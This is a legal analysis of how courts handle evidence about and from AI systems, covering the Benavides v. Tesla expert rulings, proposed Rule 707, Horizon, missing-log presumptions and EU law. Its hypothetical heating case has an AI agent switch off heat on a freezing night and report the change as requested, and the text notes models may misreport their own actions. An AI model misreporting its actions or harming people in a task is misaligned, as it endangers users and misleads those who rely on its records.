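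The memorandum "creates no new legal obligations" and does not require any particular "recordkeeping procedure", as quoted in Smalley (2026), *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*. But prosecutors consider a company's compliance program when they decide whether to bring charges, so a bank or a drug company has a strong reason to keep good logs. This does not give a crash victim or a rejected job applicant any right to see them.

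## Who may testify about an AI system

Someone has to explain an AI system's logs to the fact-finder. Witnesses of fact describe what they saw, did or thought, as the driver George McGee did in *Benavides v. Tesla*. Ordinarily, only an expert may give a technical opinion, such as that a different design would have prevented the crash. In US federal courts, the judge decides which expert opinions the jury will hear.

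### Rule 702, *Daubert* and *Frye*

A witness can qualify as an expert under Federal Rule of Evidence 702 by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education, so an expert does not need a doctorate. The expert's opinion must help the fact-finder, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case.

Since December 2023 the rule has also stated that the party offering the expert must show that the opinion more likely than not meets these conditions. This was already the law, but *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that many courts had been treating the conditions as questions of weight, which are for the jury. Suppose an expert's conclusion rests on three test drives. A judge who treats this as a question of weight admits the opinion and lets the other side challenge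 it before the jury. Under the amended text, the judge must first decide whether three drives are probably enough to support the conclusion.

To judge whether a method is reliable, courts use factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), a Supreme Court case about whether a morning-sickness drug caused birth defects. For a formula that estimates a car's speed from its skid marks, a judge would ask whether anyone has tested it, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, how often it is wrong, whether any standards control its use (such as instructions for measuring the marks), and whether accident investigators generally accept it. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court extended this reliability check to engineers and other experts who are not scientists, and let judges choose whichever factors suit the subject.

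Courts in some states, including New York and Illinois, still use the older test from *Frye v. United States* (1923) and consider only whether the relevant field generally accepts the method. A sound method that is too new to be generally accepted fails *Frye* but may pass *Daubert*, while a generally accepted method with a high error rate may pass *Frye* but fail *Daubert*. *Frye* also usually applies only to novel scientific techniques, so an engineer's opinion based on experience may get less scrutiny than it would in federal court.

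### What the experts in *Benavides* wanted to say

Both sides in *Benavides* asked Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida to exclude the other's experts. She ruled on 26 June 2025, a few weeks before the trial, in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The plaintiffs' main experts were Alan Moore, an engineer, and Mary Cummings, a professor who studies how people use automated systems. Tesla accepted that both were qualified but challenged their methods.

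Moore's first opinion was about driver monitoring. Autopilot measured the force of drivers' hands on the steering wheel to check whether they were attentive. If a driver ignored repeated warnings, the car recorded a "strikeout" and disabled automatic steering for the rest of the trip. But McGee could restore the steering feature by pulling over and shifting into park, then back into drive. The logs showed 23 strikeouts in the three months he had owned the car, including one on the final trip. Moore believed that a one-week suspension after each strikeout would have prevented the crash.

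Tesla objected that longer suspensions would have changed the timing of later strikeouts, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been off that day. Moore replied that the threat of a suspension would at least have made McGee more careful. He based this on what he called an "empirical study", which consisted of undocumented conversations with Tesla owners. Judge Bloom found Tesla's timing argument persuasive and agreed that the conversations were hardly an empirical study. She admitted the opinion anyway, because an expert does not need to be certain, an engineer may rely on experience, and Tesla could use cross-examination to expose the gaps in his opinion.

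Moore's reasoning is stronger than his study. If week-long suspensions had applied, a driver with 23 strikeouts in about 13 weeks would have spent much of that time without Autopilot or learned to pay attention. The inference that this would have prevented the crash is weaker, since people also drop phones in ordinary cars, and Moore conceded that McGee might have crashed anyway.

A stricter judge might have excluded this opinion. Bloom asked whether Moore's method was "so unreliable" as to warrant exclusion, a phrase from a 2020 decision. The amended Rule 702 instead requires the plaintiffs to show that the method is probably reliable. Bloom had stated the correct burden earlier in her order, so the older phrase may not have affected the result. Such rulings are hard to overturn on appeal because trial judges have "considerable leeway" in making them.

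Moore's second opinion was that Tesla should have prevented drivers from switching on Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. The owner's manual said the automatic steering was for highways and limited-access roads, and Card Sound Road, where McGee was driving, is a two-lane rural road. Tesla replied that the driver of a Level 2 car decides where to use its features, and that Moore had conceded he would be "reaching" into hypotheticals if he guessed what McGee would have done without Autopilot. Judge Bloom allowed the opinion. Moore did not have to rule out every other cause, and he had pointed out that Tesla already blocked the steering feature when, for example, the seatbelt was unfastened or the car was going faster than 90 mph.

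Moore's third opinion, on cruise control and braking, was that the car should have warned McGee or braked when it detected the obstacles shown in the logs and the augmented video. Tesla argued that McGee had overridden the cruise control by pressing the accelerator, that the system was never designed to prevent this kind of crash, and that Moore could not name another car that would have prevented it. Bloom left it to the jury to decide which functions were still on. She also held that the plaintiffs did not need to identify a better car, because under Florida law a product can be defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

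Bloom excluded Moore's last two opinions. He said that Tesla gave new owners too little training, but he did not explain what the training lacked, what standard it should have met, or why more of it would have reduced the risk. He also said that putting beta software in a car exposed McGee to significant risk, but Bloom found that he had not shown what carmakers mean by "beta" or how much more dangerous such software is. Courts call such reasoning *ipse dixit*, meaning that the claim rests only on the expert's word.

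Cummings also said that Tesla's training was inadequate, and Bloom admitted the opinion because evidence supported it. McGee had received no training, and Tesla's own experts acknowledged that drivers mostly learned the system by trial and error. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself. The evidence was still thin, because the survey implies that about 93% of the drivers did not have that misconception, and Cummings had no study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused people. McGee also testified that he knew the car was not self-driving.

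Bloom also admitted Cummings's other opinions. On driver monitoring, Tesla said the car had detected McGee's hands on the wheel during the 20 seconds before the crash, so a slow warning could not have mattered. The plaintiffs argued that the same fact showed the sensor was measuring the wrong thing, because McGee had a hand on the wheel while looking for his phone. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* adds that Tesla owners used to trick the sensor by wedging an orange or a water bottle in the wheel.

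A judge may admit an expert's opinion without checking every fact in it. In her opinion on where drivers could use Autopilot, Cummings cited GM and Ford as companies that restricted their systems to suitable highways. Tesla replied that only GM could do this in 2019, which seems to be right, since Ford launched BlueCruise in 2021. The mistake weakens her claim about the industry, but GM's example still suggests that the safeguard was feasible, and a Tesla expert had acknowledged that Tesla could have imposed the limit.

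Tesla's expert Ryan Harrington had tested the warning and braking systems of a 2019 Mercedes, Subaru and Volvo. Tesla wanted to show that no car from that year would have prevented the crash. Because Harrington was in effect recreating the crash, Judge Bloom required his tests to be substantially similar to it, and she compared each phase of testing with the Key Largo crash.

| Phase | What Harrington tested | Ruling |
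|---|---|---|
| 1 | Daytime approach at 25 mph to the rear of a target in the same lane | Excluded |
| 2 | Nighttime approach at about 60 mph to the side of a vehicle, with the driver swerving about 1.6 seconds before impact | Admitted |
| 3 | Nighttime approach by a robot driver at McGee's speed, with a black Chevrolet Tahoe behind recreated road signs | Admitted |

None of the three cars had its driver-assistance features switched on. Tesla said this matched the crash because McGee had overridden Autopilot, but the plaintiffs said Autopilot was still on. Bloom said she would probably tell the jury about the setting and let them decide what an accurate recreation would be. Three cars are also a small sample for a conclusion about every manufacturer, but that was an argument for cross-examination.

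Bloom's rulings are more useful to later litigants than the jury's verdict, because the jury gave no reasons. She was lenient about informal methods when the expert connected an opinion to the logs, the manual or witness testimony, and strict when the expert did not.

### Evidence about an AI system and evidence from one

It is easy to confuse whether an expert may give an opinion about an AI system, as Moore did about Autopilot, with whether a party may use an AI system's output to prove something else, such as who appears in a photograph. The same record can raise either question. The augmented video is evidence about the system if the plaintiffs use it to prove that Autopilot detected a pedestrian, but if they use it to prove where the pedestrian was standing, they are relying on the software to have located the pedestrian correctly.

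Rule 702 applies in both situations if an expert presents the evidence, but there is a gap when no expert does. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin says that no US evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit (article abstract, reproduced in Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*).

The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which Furman chairs, tried to close this gap with a new Rule 707. The version it published in August 2025 applied Rule 702's four conditions to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert, if a person would have to be an expert to testify to the same conclusion. It exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments".

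According to Furman, the committee had received 59 written comments on proposed Rule 707 by the deadline. Three supported the rule outright, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. Many critics thought the term "machine-generated" was far too broad. Some feared that the rule would encourage parties to do without an expert, and WLF's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) argued that it would let in more unreliable testimony. Others thought the rule addressed an imaginary problem, and a submission in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) doubted that anyone would risk offering such technical evidence without an expert.

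The Justice Department also called the problem hypothetical and preferred no rule. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee that defenders were already seeing such evidence. She distinguished a program that copies the contents of a phone, which may not need an expert, from an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns and infers relationships between people. Owens has the better argument about where to draw the line, because the second tool does an analyst's job. Her evidence consists of examples, so it is harder to say how often such output reaches a jury without an expert.

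On 7 May 2026 the committee discussed a revised text. It replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", drops the exemption for instruments and requires reasonable notice to the other side. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In "exceptional circumstances", the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

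Members of the advisory committee preferred this version to two stricter ones that always required an expert, but they decided not to publish it for another round of comments. The committee reported the rule to the judiciary's Standing Committee for that body's June meeting, for information and not for approval. Some accounts wrongly suggest that a higher body rejected the rule. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, for example, describes it as "sent back for revision".

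LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes an October 2026 symposium at which the committee planned to hear from technologists and litigators on whether proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is necessary and, if so, how to write it. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the rule, amid concerns about the burden on litigators and the difficulty of defining AI. Even before that, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

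Bellin would close the gap by treating AI statements as hearsay. The hearsay rule generally bars witnesses from repeating what someone else told them, with many exceptions. The committee had considered the rule a poor fit because its usual remedy is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin replies that hearsay law already has a good framework for deciding which out-of-court statements a jury should hear.

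None of these proposals would have changed much in *Benavides*, where experts presented the technical opinions. But evidence about an AI system is harder to distinguish from evidence produced by one when one model has graded another's answers, because the grades are both. An expert who relies on them has to show under Rule 702 that the grader is reliable. If a company gave the jury only a printout of the scores, it would raise the problem Rule 707 was meant to address, which is machine output offered without an expert to show that it is reliable.

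### The questions judges should ask

The *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which the National Academies and the Federal Judicial Center publish for judges, has a chapter on AI in its fourth edition. In it, Baker and Hobart (2025), in *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, say that judges do not need to be able to write code but should be able to answer four sets of questions:

- How is someone using the model, or proposing to use it, and did its designers intend that use?
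- Does the fact-finder understand its strengths, limitations and risks, such as bias?
- Is the application authentic, relevant, reliable and material to the issue, and does the law allow its use or admission?
- Did an algorithm, a human or both make any "judicial decision", and does the record allow someone to review it?

The last set is about courts that use AI themselves, such as in bail decisions. The first set is the most helpful for disputes about a system's capability. It would have exposed the problem with Workado's detector, which its maker had built for academic writing but sold for every kind of text. None of the four sets covers which version of a system the expert examined, but Baker and Hobart warn that an algorithm may change from one day to the next. They also tell courts to examine each system on its own facts and not simply rely on precedent. A judge in a later Autopilot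 case should therefore be wary of relying on Bloom's conclusions about 2019 software.

The draft note to Rule 707 lists more practical questions, which judges can use even if the rule never takes effect. Has anyone validated the system in circumstances similar to those in the case? What records does the system keep or delete, and can someone reproduce the output? Have people independent of the developer evaluated the system, and do they and the opposing party have access to it?

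The note also covers systems that nobody can fully explain, including today's large language models. It says a judge should usually find such a process unreliable, but that an expert can overcome the problem by describing how the developer trained the system and showing a low error rate in validation studies. This is a sensible compromise, because an expert can measure how often a model is wrong without knowing why it gave a particular answer.

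### Experts who depend on the maker

The people who know an AI system best usually work for the company that made it, which can put an outside expert at a disadvantage. In *Benavides*, Cummings could not say exactly how Tesla should have designed its braking software, and said that Tesla's engineers would have to answer that. Tesla argued that she knew too little about the software to give an opinion. Bloom rejected the argument because Florida's consumer-expectations test did not require proof of a better design. In a state that does require it, the same gap in her knowledge might have defeated the claim.

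Company experts may know of faults in a system and fail to disclose them, a problem that became notorious in the British Post Office scandal. The Post Office used records from Horizon, which was ordinary accounting software, not AI, to bring charges of theft and false accounting against people who ran its branches. Gareth Jenkins, an engineer at Horizon's supplier, Fujitsu, gave evidence about the software's reliability, including at the 2010 trial of Seema Misra, who went to prison. In 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office concluded that Jenkins had known of bugs he did not disclose and had breached an expert's duties. Jenkins later told a public inquiry that nobody had properly explained those duties to him. The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction in 2021.

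Hiring outside testers only partly solves this. Anyone can buy a car and test it, as Harrington did, but a laboratory needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model or a model's internal workings. A laboratory that hopes to test the next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one, even if nobody asks it to. In the TrueAllele cases, the developer had co-written most of the published studies meant to validate the program.

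The legal system already has ways to handle interested witnesses. The plaintiffs' hired experts had an interest too, and a lawyer can ask any expert who is paying, who gave access, and on what terms. Company witnesses are also especially convincing when their evidence hurts the company, as when Tesla's expert admitted that Tesla could have limited Autopilot to suitable roads. These methods can address bias that the other side can see, but they did not help Misra, because her lawyers could not cross-examine Jenkins about bugs they did not know existed.

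It is better for a court to order access to an AI system than for an expert to rely on the developer's goodwill. The court can require the developer to let the expert run agreed tests under a confidentiality order, and the developer cannot withdraw that access because it dislikes the results.

### Who should choose the expert

Courts can also change who chooses the experts or how they give evidence.

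| Method | Who chooses the expert | How the parties test the opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Party experts | Each side | Cross-examination and a rival expert |
| Court-appointed expert (US Rule 706) | The judge, who may ask the parties for names | Either side may question the expert before and at trial, and may still call its own |
| Single joint expert (England) | The parties together, or the court if they cannot agree | Written questions and, if the judge allows it, cross-examination |
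| Concurrent evidence (Australia) | Each side | The experts meet, list their disagreements in a joint report, and answer questions side by side |

US judges rarely appoint their own experts, but doing so can work well. In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), a dispute over whether one company's program infringed the copyright in another's, the trial judge appointed Randall Davis, an AI researcher at MIT, to explain how the programs worked. An appeals court approved, noting that Davis had been instrumental in making the technology understandable but that the judge had still decided the facts himself.

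A single joint expert costs less than separate experts for each side but has more influence on the outcome. In *Coopers Payen v Southampton Container Terminal* (2003), a heavy industrial press had toppled from a trailer, and a jointly instructed engineer gave evidence about the trailer's speed. The Court of Appeal said that if a joint expert is the only witness on a point, it is difficult to imagine a judge deciding that the expert is wrong, but if there is other evidence, the judge must weigh all of it. A joint expert suits a question such as how fast a car was going. Relying on one is riskier when competent researchers may disagree, for example about whether a language model can give serious help to a novice virologist, because the choice of expert could decide the case.

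Australian judges often hear rival experts together, which lawyers call "hot-tubbing". Justice Steven Rares used the practice in *Strong Wise v Esso* (2010), a case about a container ship's anchor that ruptured a gas pipeline near Melbourne. He has argued that experts are more careful when a colleague who understands the subject sits beside them and can expose a bad answer at once. In an AI case, the experts' meeting before trial might be even more valuable. They could agree on which version of the system to test, which tools to give it and how many attempts to allow, and then run the test together. The judge would then only have to resolve their disagreement about what the result means.

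When a court hears experts together, a company engineer would know things about the system that an outside expert did not, so the method works best once both have had the same access. A court-appointed expert can make this access easier to arrange, because a developer that fears showing its model to an opponent's consultant has less reason to object to a neutral expert. Neutral experts may be hard to find, since many leading AI researchers have worked for the large developers or taken funding from them. A judge should ask about those ties before appointing an expert, because jurors who learn that the court chose the witness may not think to ask about them.

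## Who loses when the evidence is missing

Even a neutral expert with full access cannot interpret a log that nobody kept. A fact-finder who cannot tell what happened still has to decide the case, and the party with the burden of proof loses. In most lawsuits the evidence favors one side clearly enough that the burden makes little difference. The burden matters more in cases about AI systems, because often the only record of what the system did is what its provider chose to keep.

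Suppose a woman lets an AI agent run the heating in her house through an account she shares with a paid caregiver. One freezing night the agent turns the heating off, and she is hospitalized with hypothermia. The thermostat's memory shows that the command came from the agent at 1:12 a.m. A notification on her phone reads "Heating off, as requested." She says she was asleep, and the caregiver says he didn't ask for it. The provider says one of them must have asked, but it kept no logs, so nobody can check.

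If no special rule applies, she has to prove her case against the provider with the thermostat record and two witnesses, which might be enough. But if the judge still has real doubt about who asked for what, the provider wins, and so benefits from having kept no logs. Several legal rules can change who bears the risk of missing evidence, though one of them makes it harder to challenge a machine.

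| Device | What triggers it | Effect | How the other side answers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Rule 37(e)(2) | A party loses electronic evidence, intending to deprive its opponent of it | The court may presume that the evidence was unfavorable | Show that the loss was innocent or merely careless |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The company withholds evidence, for example, or proof is too difficult and a defect is likely | The court presumes a defect, causation or both | Prove that the product was safe or did not cause the harm |
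| English computer presumption | A party in a criminal case relies on a computer's output | The court presumes that the computer was working properly | Point to evidence that it was not |
| British equality duty | A public body uses a system that might discriminate | The body acts unlawfully if it did not investigate | Show that it made reasonable inquiries |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Training a model took more than $10^{25}$ operations | The law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities | Show that this model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk |

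### Lost logs in US federal courts

When a party has lost evidence, a court may draw an adverse inference, which means assuming the evidence would have hurt that party. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits this inference for electronic evidence in federal courts. The party must have had a duty to preserve the information because it was in a lawsuit or anticipated one, and must have failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it. The information must also be impossible to restore or replace. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a consultant recovered the crash data, so it was not lost under the rule.

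If these conditions hold and the loss harms the other side's case, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as letting the jury hear that the logs are missing. An adverse inference requires a further finding that the party acted with "intent to deprive another party of the information's use in the litigation". If the judge finds this, the judge may even dismiss the case or enter judgment against the party that lost the evidence.

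Some courts used to allow the inference for mere negligence, as the federal appeals court in New York did in 2002. The current rule, which requires intent, dates from 2015. Allman (2020) opens a study of the rule by quoting a description of this stricter requirement as its biggest change. The US District Court for the District of Maryland applied the rule in *Fowler v. Tenth Planet, Inc*: "Negligent or even grossly negligent behavior will not suffice."

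Intent is hard to prove, but judges can infer it from conduct. In *Skanska v. Bagelheads* (2023), a construction company's barges broke loose in a hurricane, and the company then failed to preserve data from several employees' phones. An appeals court upheld an adverse inference, although nobody had produced a message ordering anyone to destroy evidence.

In the heating case, Rule 37(e) does not help the woman because it covers the loss of existing information and creates no duty to make records. It probably does not help her either if the provider deletes its logs automatically after 30 days and first hears about the accident on day 40. If she complains on day 10 and an employee forgets to stop the deletion, the judge can let the jury hear about the loss but cannot tell them to assume that the logs supported her. The judge can give that instruction only if someone let the logs disappear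 to defeat her claim.

The rule therefore treats a company that never kept logs better than one that kept them and carelessly lost them. A lawyer who cared only about avoiding sanctions could sensibly advise a client to record as little as possible.

State courts have their own rules. In Texas, where the Katy crash happened, *Brookshire Brothers v. Aldridge* (2014) also generally requires intent, but makes an exception if a party's negligence irreparably deprives its opponent of any meaningful way to present a case. The exception would help some people whose evidence a company carelessly deleted, but it too applies only to evidence that once existed.

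### The EU's presumptions of defect

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, lets people claim compensation for harm caused by a defective product without proving that the maker was careless. It treats software as a product, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

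The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original text covered only products launched after that date, and the old law covered only those launched before it, so neither would have applied to a product launched that day. A correction in May 2026 brought that day under the new directive.

The Directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must have in force by 9 December 2026. Germany's cabinet, for example, approved a bill in December 2025. If a state misses the deadline, a claimant generally cannot enforce the Directive directly against a private company, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove in claims about AI, but withdrew it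 in 2025.

Under Article 10, the claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under Article 9, a claimant who has shown that the claim is plausible can get a court order for relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and can require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form. Court-ordered disclosure is a bigger change in countries such as Germany, where parties have traditionally had no broad right to each other's documents, than it would be in the US.

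The court must then presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that Article 9 requires it to disclose.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use.

The court also presumes causation if the product is defective and the harm is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. Under Article 10(4), the court must presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and, despite disclosure, faces "excessive difficulties", in particular because of technical or scientific complexity. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Directive, gives machine learning as an example of complex technology and says that claimants do not have to explain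 an AI system's characteristics to show that they face such difficulties. The defendant can rebut all these presumptions.

How much Article 10(4) helps will depend on the country. The ordinary civil standard in Ireland is already "more likely than not", so the presumption adds little there if "likely" means the same thing. In Germany, where the judge must be convinced that a fact is true, the presumption could decide many cases.

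The woman in the heating case would probably win, but not just because the logs are missing. She would naturally argue that the provider has failed to disclose them. The provider can reply that logs it never made are not at its disposal, which seems right on the wording of Article 9. If it also withheld design documents or test results that it does have, the court would presume a defect. She could also get that presumption if the law had required the agent to keep logs, because another recital gives failure to do so as an example of breaching a safety requirement. But the EU's general logging duties for AI cover only high-risk systems, and an agent that controls domestic heating is unlikely to be one.

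Her best route is Article 10(4). She cannot reconstruct why a language model sent a command, and the thermostat record and the witnesses make it fairly likely that the model acted without a request. She can also argue that it does not matter who asked. People are entitled to expect a heating agent to check before leaving a house unheated on a freezing night, so the missing check would be the defect. The court would then presume that the defect caused her hypothermia. To rebut this, the provider would want to show what happened that night, which the logs would have recorded.

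She would get none of this help if the agent had instead made a bad investment for her. The Directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of personal files, but not purely financial loss.

### The English presumption that the computer was right

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly until someone points to evidence that it was not, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). This judge-made common law rule favors whoever relies on the computer. Until 1999, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a party using a computer's output to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the output. Parliament then repealed the section, leaving only the common law rule.

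The court presumes that a computer system was reliable, but the defendant only has to point to some evidence of a fault, and the prosecution must then prove reliability. This presumption helped to convict the subpostmasters, the branch operators in the Horizon scandal. Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025) puts the reported number of convictions at over 900. When Horizon showed that money was missing, a subpostmaster had to point to a fault to challenge the figure, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the fault records. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* adds that the subpostmasters were neither IT experts nor forensic accountants, so they could not find the errors themselves.

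The presumption was one of several causes. It let prosecutors start from the position that Horizon's figures were correct. The Post Office also failed to disclose problems that it should have, and many subpostmasters pleaded guilty. In 2019 the High Court found in a civil case that bugs in the software had caused false shortfalls.

In the heating case, the presumption would not help the woman either. According to Mayer Brown, lawmakers introduced no equivalent for civil cases, so an English judge would apply the ordinary burden of proof. She would lose if the judge remained in doubt. If the judge borrowed the criminal presumption, it would favor the provider, because a properly working agent would presumably have turned the heating off only if someone had asked.

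A claimant who lacks evidence has a better chance if the provider broke a duty to keep records. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), a ship's crewman claimed that noise had damaged his hearing, but his employer had failed in its duty to measure noise levels. The Court of Appeal held that a defendant whose breach of duty makes evidence unavailable risks having the facts found against it.

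The missing logs could also hurt the caregiver. Suppose prosecutors charge him with willful neglect and rely on the notification that someone had requested the change. The court would presume that the agent was working properly when it wrote the notification. To rebut that presumption, he would need evidence of a fault, but the provider kept no logs that might have shown one. The prosecution would still have to prove his guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and his denial might be enough to raise that doubt. But the gap in the provider's records would weaken his defense, even though he had no control over them.

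The presumption also fits language models badly because, unlike a thermometer, a language model can work exactly as its developer built it and still write a false sentence about what it has done. Proof that the agent had no fault would therefore do little to show that the notification was true.

The government's review has moved slowly since the Ministry of Justice took evidence between January and April 2025. In March 2026, Lord Beamish, who campaigned for the subpostmasters, complained that the government had put the subject in the "too hard to deal with" category, according to Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Baroness Chakrabarti had proposed an amendment to change the law. Hansard records that her earlier version would have required prosecutors to reasonably demonstrate that their hardware and software were reliable. Westminster Brief, which reproduces the March debate,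 shows that she withdrew the amendment in favor of changes to court rules and guidance for prosecutors. The bill has since become law as the *Victims and Courts Act 2026*.

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the criminal courts' procedural rules, had computer evidence on its agenda for May 2026. But the rules it made in June, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, changed neither the part on expert evidence nor the part on hearsay, and the presumption remained in place. At the committee's *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026*, members agreed that they could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption also comes from the common law, so procedural rules may not be able to do much about it.

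Thimbleby's *Law reform driven by understanding computers* proposes reversing the presumption that a computer was working, so that courts could exclude unreliable output. Jo Hamilton, a wrongly convicted subpostmaster, also told Computer Weekly that "the prosecution should have to prove" the computer was working. But New Law Journal points out that a great many prosecutions, including for rape and fraud, involve computer evidence, so a change could affect how quickly courts finish cases.

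Lord Arbuthnot replied to this kind of worry in the March debate by saying that France, Germany and India all demand more proof of computer evidence than England does, and that their criminal courts "have not ground to a halt". *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* (Lawal, Paul and colleagues, 2025) proposes an intermediate option, with tiers of scrutiny and a separate tier for complex AI systems. This seems better than one rule for everything, because a court should not need the same proof for a breath-test machine as for an AI agent's account of its own actions. But tiers would not answer Baroness Kidron's question in the March debate about how people can challenge a system they have no proper access to.

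### A duty to investigate

In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal did not have to decide whether a facial recognition system was biased, because the police had never properly tried to find out. The force had used cameras to compare faces in public places with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, said the cameras had scanned him twice. He argued, among other things, that the force had neglected the public sector equality duty, which requires British public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination.

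Bridges could not have proved that the software was biased. His expert, Anil Jain, said he could not assess this without access to the training data, which the manufacturer, NEC, treated as commercially confidential. The force had some figures on the people its system had flagged, but it deleted nearly everyone else's data almost immediately to protect their privacy, so it could not calculate error rates for different groups.

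Under the ordinary burden of proof, these gaps would have defeated a claim that depended on proving bias. The court accepted that the deletion was a proper safeguard and that NEC had understandable reasons for secrecy. But the force had never satisfied itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable bias on grounds of race or sex. It could not meet its own duty by relying on NEC's assurances. A reasonable independent test would have been a good defence, even if it left some uncertainty.

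The National Physical Laboratory later tested NEC's software for South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police. It reported in 2023 that false matches did not differ significantly between groups at the setting the police were using, but that Black people were falsely matched more often at some lower settings. This finding is much more useful than a ruling on whether Bridges had proved bias, because the police can use it to avoid those settings.

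The equality duty applies to public bodies and others carrying out public functions, so it would not ordinarily apply to the company behind the heating agent. But if a local council gave the agent to elderly residents, the council would have to consider whether the agent worked worse for some groups, for instance because it misunderstood certain accents.

### Presuming capability from computing power

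The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication). The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which regulators would struggle to prove for every new model. Under Article 51, a model with such capabilities is classed as having "systemic risk", and its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and tampering.

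A common estimate of training computation is $C \approx 6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and $D$ is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. For 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives $6 \times 10^{11} \times 1.5 \times 10^{13} = 9 \times 10^{24}$, just below the threshold. With 120 billion parameters, the total is $1.08 \times 10^{25}$, just above it. The two models might have nearly the same capabilities, but the developer can calculate the figure from its own records, without anyone having to agree on a test.

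Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. With the notification, the developer may argue that the model's specific characteristics mean that it exceptionally does not present systemic risks. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated, the classification stands, and the developer can challenge that decision in the EU's courts. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risks if other evidence, such as its capabilities or number of users, shows an equivalent impact.

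A developer would most naturally try to rebut the presumption with low test scores, but these are only as reliable as the effort made to elicit the model's full capability. It makes sense to require the developer to show that this effort was thorough, because it has the model and the staff to test it.

The threshold will become a worse guide to capability if nobody adjusts it. Developers keep getting more capability out of the same amount of computation, so a new model below the threshold may outperform an old one above it. The Commission has the power to change the threshold for this reason. A court in a damages case should not treat the classification as proof that a model could do a particular harmful thing, because the presumption is about the general level of the model's capabilities.

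### The case against shifting the burden

Presumptions can make companies pay for harm that their systems did not cause. Suppose 100 people bring claims like the heating case, neither side has useful evidence, and the agent acted without a request in 30 of the cases. Under the ordinary burden, all 100 lose, and the courts decide 30 cases wrongly. If the courts presume the agent was at fault, all 100 win, and the courts decide 70 cases wrongly. A presumption reduces errors only if the agent was at fault in more than half the cases.

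Article 10(4) deals with part of this problem by requiring claimants to show first that a defect or a causal link is likely. Rule 37(e) deals with it by requiring intent before a court can infer that lost evidence was unfavorable. Someone who deliberately destroys a log probably feared what was in it, so the inference is likely to be true. A company's failure to keep logs in the first place is much weaker evidence, since a small company may have kept none to save money.

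The arithmetic also depends on the number of cases without logs staying the same. If providers lose whenever they have no logs, many will start keeping them, and courts can then decide later cases on evidence. This is the best argument for shifting the burden, but it applies only to records the provider could reasonably have kept.

Critics can reply that companies will then keep huge numbers of useless records. This has happened before, and the committee that drafted the 2015 version of Rule 37(e) worried that companies were spending too much on preserving data because they feared sanctions. With AI systems, the records may also include details of users' illnesses and family arguments, which hackers could steal and opposing parties could demand in discovery.

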